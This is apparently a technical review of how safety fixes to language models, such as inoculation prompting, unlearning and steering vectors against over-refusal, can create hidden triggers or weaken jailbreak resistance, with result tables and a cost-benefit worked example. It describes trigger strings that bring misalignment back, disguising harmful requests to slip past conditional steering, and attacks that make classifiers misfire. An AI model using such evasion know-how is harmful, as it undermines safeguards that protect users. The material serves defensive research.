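A prompt's wording does not reliably predict whether it will act as a trigger. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained inoculated models on five kinds of bad advice. In the smaller model, 1.2% of answers were misaligned with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. Some of that increase may come from the model following the prompt, which is an instruction to be malicious. Harmless prompts that bring misalignment back are better evidence of a learned trigger.

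For each candidate prompt, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model began its answer and computed its cosine similarity with the average activation on the inoculated training examples. They compared this measure with the text similarity between the candidate prompt and the inoculation prompt. The table gives each measure's average rank correlation with how often the trait returned. The second trait was writing in capitals.

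| Trait and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity fails badly for capital letters, perhaps because an instruction to avoid capitals looks a lot like one to use them. The activations seem to capture the difference between the two. The best layer was near the middle of the 7B model for misalignment and near the end for capital letters.

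This evidence of a shared internal feature is stronger than the evidence for inserted refusals, but it is still only a correlation. Kwon and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the trait appeared or disappeared. A developer could test this by subtracting the average activation without the inoculation prompt from the average with it, then adding the difference while the model runs without any prompt. If the trait returns in the fixed model and the same addition has little effect in the original model, the fix has tied the trait to that internal state.

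Inoculation can also weaken a trigger. Tan and colleagues trained a model on data in which a special string always accompanied insecure code. Without inoculation, the string later caused the model to give misaligned answers. Telling the model in a training prompt that it would misbehave when it saw an unusual token largely prevented this, even though the prompt did not name the string. Prompts that did not mention such a token worked much less well.

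### Running the check

The developer should first list the inputs that the fix could have taught the model to recognise. Comparing word frequencies in the fix's training data with those in ordinary text will find many of them, but the list should also include templates and output formats.

| Fix | What to insert | Harmless tasks | Failure to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Terms common in the forgotten material | General questions, including ones on neighbouring subjects | Wrong answers |
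| Stronger refusal | Words and templates common in refused training requests | The product's usual tasks, including documents to read | Refusals |
| Inoculation or diluted bad data | Training prompts, paraphrases, opposites and training formats | Open-ended questions | Misaligned answers |

The developer then runs both models on the same tasks with and without each insertion. Any extra text can make a task harder, so the quantity to report is

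trigger effect = (rise in the fixed model's failure rate) − (rise in the original model's failure rate)

Inserting the forgotten term raised the RMU model's failure rate by 9.5 points and lowered the original model's by 1.4. The trigger effect is the difference, 9.5 − (−1.4) = 10.9 points. The noise repair reduced it by a little under half, to 6.0 points. Comparing the two models only on the altered questions would have mixed this effect with the small loss of accuracy that unlearning caused on ordinary questions.

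As a control, the developer should also test unrelated insertions of similar length and rarity. If a rare chemical name damages an unlearned model as much as a term it was trained to forget, the model has become fragile in general and the fix has not created a specific trigger. The attacks on Llama Guard showed that position also matters, so the developer should try each insertion at the start, at the end and inside any document that the model reads.

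A list drawn up by hand will miss triggers that nobody would guess. With Kwon and colleagues' method, a developer can rank thousands of candidate prompts by their activations without generating any answers, and then test the highest-ranked ones in full. For refusal, the developer can run an automated search on both models for text that triggers refusals of harmless requests, as is done to find jailbreaks.

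## Choosing a remedy when a fix weakens resistance to attack

A developer whose fix fails the jailbreak tests can drop it, weaken it, rebuild it or add another safeguard around it. Dropping the fix is simplest, so the other options are worth using only if they give better results. The remedies below run roughly from least to most resource-intensive. Published results probably overstate how well the remedies work, because most of the main experiments used either plain harmful requests or attacks that weren't designed to defeat the remedy. Attacks adapted to a defense, like those of Nasr and colleagues, are much harder to withstand.

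### Lowering the strength

Lowering the strength of a steering vector needs no new data, and in the safety-margin account, halving the strength halves the loss of margin. But it also reduces the benefit of steering, sometimes to almost nothing before the model is safe. When Mahmoud and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B away from hallucination, they had to give up about 90% of the gain in accuracy to reduce attack success on AdvBench to about 2%.

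Reducing the strength of the fix is most promising when random vectors of the same length do nearly as much damage as the fix. This remedy has failed if attacks still succeed too often at the lowest strength that gives a useful benefit. For a fine-tuned model, the equivalent is to scale down the weight update.

### Adding harmful requests to the vector's data

A vector built only from harmless requests contains no information about what the model should keep refusing. In a preliminary experiment called STEER-BIND, Xiong and colleagues paired 50 harmless instructions with compliant openings and 50 harmful prompts with refusals, then extracted a steering vector from the mixture. They compared this vector with their original compliance vector in Llama 3 8B.

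| Measure | No steering | Compliance vector | STEER-BIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Attack success, plain requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| Attack success, CoP | 73% | 93% | 76% |

CoP adapts to the steered model's answers, so it is a tougher test than a fixed list of jailbreaks. But the experiment gives little evidence on whether STEER-BIND keeps the benefit of steering, since the model refused almost no harmless requests to begin with. The 93% is also hard to reconcile with the main results, where the same attack on the same model with compliance steering succeeded 81.25% of the time. If 81.25% is the baseline, STEER-BIND lowered attack success by 5 points instead of 17.

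The mixed data may have produced a vector that pushes the model less strongly towards compliance. A fixed vector moves every request by the same amount at the layer where the developer adds it, regardless of the data used to create it. Comparing STEER-BIND with the original vector at a lower strength would test this explanation, but Xiong and colleagues do not report this comparison.

The larger test by Goyal and Daumé is less encouraging, because adding harmful requests to the data clearly improved jailbreak resistance for only one of four methods. A developer who tries this remedy can therefore expect refusals of plain harmful requests to recover first, but that wouldn't show that refusals of jailbroken requests have recovered too.

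### Making the vector perpendicular to true refusal

Partial orthogonalisation tries to separate mistaken refusals from justified ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, compute a true refusal vector v by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They compute a false refusal vector w in the same way, using harmless requests that sound harmful in place of the harmful ones. With v scaled to length 1, they remove some of the overlap:

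w' = w − λv(v·w)

The developer then ablates w' from the model's activations. When λ is 1, w' is perpendicular to v. The method needs only 128 requests of each kind, and the developer can build the ablation into the weights, so the model doesn't run any slower.

The next table shows the share of requests that Llama 2 7B answered after each ablation. OR-Bench and XSTest contain harmless requests that sound harmful.

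| Vector ablated | Harmful requests | OR-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| True refusal | 93.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| False refusal | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| False refusal, made perpendicular | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

The perpendicular vector kept much of the benefit with little apparent harm. It also worked in larger models, raising compliance on OR-Bench from 4.7% to 30.5% in Llama 2 70B. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning fell by at most about a point.

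Lowering λ fixes more over-refusal. When a user asked how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking, Llama 2 7B refused with λ at 1. At 0.8 it answered but warned that this could harm the fish's health, and at 0.6 it gave full instructions. But lowering λ also weakens the refusal signal, and this loss grows faster as λ falls. If v = (1, 0), w = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation points along v, ablating w' removes 2% of the activation's refusal signal when λ is 0.8, 8% when λ is 0.6 and 36% when λ is 0. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping λ between 0.8 and 1 for three of the four models in which they varied it.

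The method's main safety tests used only plain harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé later found that it weakened jailbreak resistance in all four models they tested, even though safety on plain requests barely changed. One possible reason is that a good jailbreak has already suppressed most of the signal along v, so protecting v does little. If the model still refuses, it may be responding mainly to suspicious wording, and the fix removes that response.

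Making a vector perpendicular to the refusal direction also does not prevent any damage the vector does through other directions. Most of the damage from Li and colleagues' trait vectors came through those other directions.

### Steering only when a condition is met

Another approach is to leave most requests alone. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a vector only if the prompt meets a condition:

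h' = h + f(h)αv

Here f(h) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The method checks the condition by measuring how closely the prompt's activation aligns with a condition vector, which comes from contrasting prompts such as harmful and harmless ones. An automatic search picks the layer, the threshold, and whether the similarity must be above or below that threshold.

Lee and colleagues used this to increase refusals in models that refused too little. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, refusal of harmful requests rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Qwen 1.5 and OLMo showed similar patterns. But the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests. A fix for over-refusal needs a condition that separates harmful requests from harmless ones even when their wording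 suggests the opposite.

An attacker can try to disguise a request so that it lands on the wrong side of the condition. How much this matters depends on what the condition switches on:

| Steering used | Effect of disguising a harmful request as harmless |
|---|---|
| Adds refusal to harmful requests | The request escapes the extra refusal, but the model's original refusal remains |
| Adds compliance to harmless requests | The request gets the full push towards compliance |

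Adding compliance is the natural design for an over-refusal fix, but it is more dangerous, because an attacker who successfully disguises a harmful request as harmless faces the same weakened model as before the remedy. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbroken requests lie close to harmless ones, which suggests that many existing jailbreaks would already work as disguises.

In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested conditional refusal against seven jailbreaks. In Qwen2.5 7B, conditional refusal raised the average share of attacks that failed from 21% to 67%, but a role-play prompt called AIM failed only 25% of the time with or without it. Adding a refusal vector for every request stopped AIM completely. The condition therefore probably missed most of the AIM prompts, although the comparison isn't exact because the two methods used different refusal vectors.

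The condition also misfired on harmless requests. With conditional steering, all three models scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems. Sheng and colleagues think the problems were wrongly classified as harmful requests. Conditional steering was a rival to their own method, and more careful tuning might have avoided such an extreme result. Still, a developer should measure how often the condition switches on for every kind of task the product handles.

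### Leaving chosen activations unchanged

Sheng and colleagues' own method, AlphaSteer, replaces the on-off condition with a push that depends on the activation itself:

h' = h + λΔh

The matrix Δ must map harmless activations to zero, so that steering does not change them, and harmful ones to the refusal vector r. To meet the first requirement, the method finds the directions in which harmless activations have almost no component and fits Δ to harmful examples using only those directions.

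Suppose every harmless activation has a zero in its third place. The method discards the first two numbers, so (4, 2, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0) and gets no push. A harmful activation of (2, 1, 3) becomes (0, 0, 3), which the matrix turns into a push of r. If a disguise changes the harmful activation to (2, 1, 0.5), the push shrinks to a sixth of r. An attacker can therefore weaken the protection gradually, without crossing a threshold.

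The next table gives the average share of the seven jailbreaks that failed, followed by the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered.

| Steering | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48%, 92% | 21%, 97% | 25%, 82% |
| Refusal vector on every request | 100%, 4% | 100%, 72% | 99%, 6% |
| Conditional steering | 81%, 90% | 67%, 94% | 73%, 76% |
| AlphaSteer | 92%, 91% | 97%, 96% | 98%, 79% |

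AlphaSteer also kept mathematics scores within two points of the original scores or raised them slightly. It did worst against an attack that puts the request in cipher, which still succeeded 37% of the time on Llama. Sheng and colleagues generated the attacks from 100 harmful questions, but in describing the main experiments they do not say whether they ran the attack searches against the steered model. They also say they do not know how well the method works on reasoning models or larger models.

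*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a worse trade-off for AlphaSteer than for its own method in three models, particularly Qwen2.5 7B. Each paper's results favor its own method, so an independent comparison would be more useful.

AlphaSteer adds refusal, so it cannot replace an over-refusal fix, but a developer could try to combine the two. AlphaSteer's harmless examples would have to include the requests that the fix is meant to recover, or the model might refuse them again. A developer could also reverse the method, so that the matrix leaves harmful activations unchanged and pushes over-refused ones towards compliance. A disguised request would then also be pushed partly towards compliance, as it would with a conditional compliance vector. Sheng and colleagues tested neither design.

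### Protecting refusal features during fine-tuning

If the fix is a fine-tuned model, the developer can train it again while protecting the features that support refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of attention heads, using a billion tokens of text. They identified features important for refusal with about 200 harmful prompts, and discarded any that also mattered for hallucination. At each training step, they removed the part of the update that lay in the space S spanned by the remaining refusal features:

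g' = g − (projection of g onto S)

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions, with and without harmful examples mixed in. In the table, "random features" means they protected 100 randomly chosen features per layer instead of the refusal features. Attack success was measured on plain requests from AdvBench.

| Training | Task accuracy, harmless data | Attack success, harmless data | Task accuracy, 10% harmful data | Attack success, 10% harmful data |
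|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 80.8% | 2.9% | 80.6% | 55.2% |
| Random features protected | 81.9% | 3.1% | 82.6% | 40.0% |
| Refusal features protected | 82.7% | 0.6% | 82.0% | 4.0% |

The random-feature control makes this result more convincing than many others. Protecting random features helped somewhat, but far less than protecting the refusal features. In Qwen2.5 7B, protecting random features made almost no difference on the data containing harmful examples, while protecting the refusal features lowered attack success on AdvBench from 14.0% to zero. The main drawbacks are that the method requires training an autoencoder and lowers average accuracy by one to two points across seven commonsense and language tasks.

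Mahmoud and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so their method may preserve refusal of plain requests while leaving the model easier to attack. They also did not compare it with adding refusals to the training data. Guo and colleagues restored refusal of plain requests by adding only ten refusal examples, so a developer should try that first.

The method suits fixes that have nothing to do with refusal, such as teaching the model a new subject. A fix for over-refusal has to change some refusal features to work. If the developer protects all of them, the training may achieve nothing, and if the developer protects too few, jailbreak resistance will still fall. The wider doubts about whether safety has a separate space in the weights also apply to this method.

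### Adding a safeguard outside the model

A separate classifier can screen requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. Its main attraction is that changing the model does not change the classifier. The share of attacks that still succeed is

a × m

where a is the attack success rate without the classifier, and m is the share of those successful attacks that the classifier misses.

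Suppose a fix doubles the share of attacks that get past the model from 20% to 40%, and the classifier misses 10% of harmful answers in general. If the classifier's mistakes are independent of the model's, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 2% to 4%. But if the classifier misses half of the attacks that get past the model, that share rises from 10% to 20%. In both cases the classifier reduces the number of successful attacks, but the fix still doubles it.

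Full independence is unlikely. A classifier that reads only the request receives the same disguised text as the model, and one built from a similar model may miss similar attacks. A classifier that reads the answer has an advantage, because a useful harmful answer has to contain harmful information. The attacker can still ask for the answer in code or spread it over several harmless-looking replies. The developer should measure m on attacks that succeeded against the fixed model, because the classifier may be much more accurate on ordinary harmful text. The fix can also change m, for example by making the model answer in JSON when the classifier was trained mostly on prose.

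The tests of the fixes give no estimate of m. Goyal and Daumé, Xiong and colleagues, and Mahmoud and colleagues used classifiers to judge whether attacks had succeeded, not to block them. A developer should not use the same classifier to block answers and to measure attack success, because it would block every answer it judged harmful and the measured success rate would be zero however many harmful answers it missed.

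Classifiers also block harmless requests. An error rate close to the one Chao and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 2 would cancel out most over-refusal fixes. Attackers can exploit such errors too, as shown by the inserted text that made Llama Guard block legitimate requests. Anyone who has the model's weights can run it without the classifier, so this remedy only protects models that users access through an interface.

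### Choosing between two versions of a fix

Every remedy changes the model that users get, so the developer has to test the model again. Xiong and colleagues recommend attack tests with and without steering whenever the vector, its layers or its strength changes. These studies do not show whether AI companies do this. A developer who builds on a company's model should check the model's 2026 system card (the safety report published with it) for attack tests run after the last change to the model's behaviour.

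The choice often comes down to how many harmless requests a fix recovers and how many extra harmful answers it allows. All the numbers in the following example are invented. A strong version of an over-refusal fix recovers 8% of all harmless requests and raises the attack success rate by 20 percentage points. A gentle version recovers 5% and raises it by 5 points. The product has 100,000 users, who each send one request, and the developer decides that one extra harmful answer is as bad as 100 recovered requests are good. The net benefit is

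recovered requests − 100 × extra harmful answers

| Attackers among users | Strong version | Gentle version | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7,992 − 100 × 20 = 5,992 | 4,995 − 100 × 5 = 4,495 | Strong |
| 0.5% | 7,960 − 100 × 100 = −2,040 | 4,975 − 100 × 25 = 2,475 | Gentle |
| 2% | 7,840 − 100 × 400 = −32,160 | 4,900 − 100 × 100 = −5,100 | No fix |

The strong version is best when fewer than about 0.2% of users are attackers, and the gentle version is best between 0.2% and 1%. Above 1%, the original model is best. If an extra harmful answer were as bad as 1,000 recovered requests are good, the two limits would fall to 0.02% and 0.1%. Some kinds of harm are worse than others, so it makes sense to do the calculation separately for, say, insults and weapons.

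Uncertainty in the attack test can change the decision. Suppose the gentle version's measured rise of 5 points has a confidence interval from 0 to 10. With 0.5% attackers, a true rise of 10 points would lower its net benefit from 2,475 to −25. A cautious developer would use the upper end of the interval or test more requests before deciding.

Adding a classifier could make the strong version the better choice. If the classifier blocked 90% of the extra harmful answers, with the same share of attackers, the strong version's net benefit would rise to 6,960 and the gentle version's to 4,725, before subtracting any harmless requests it blocked. This result holds only if the 90% was measured on attacks that had already beaten the fixed model.

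The share of attackers is the hardest number to estimate, and it may change after release. Attackers can retry, so the developer should count how many eventually succeed instead of assuming each makes only one request. They can also move to whichever product is easiest to break, so a weaker model may attract more of them.
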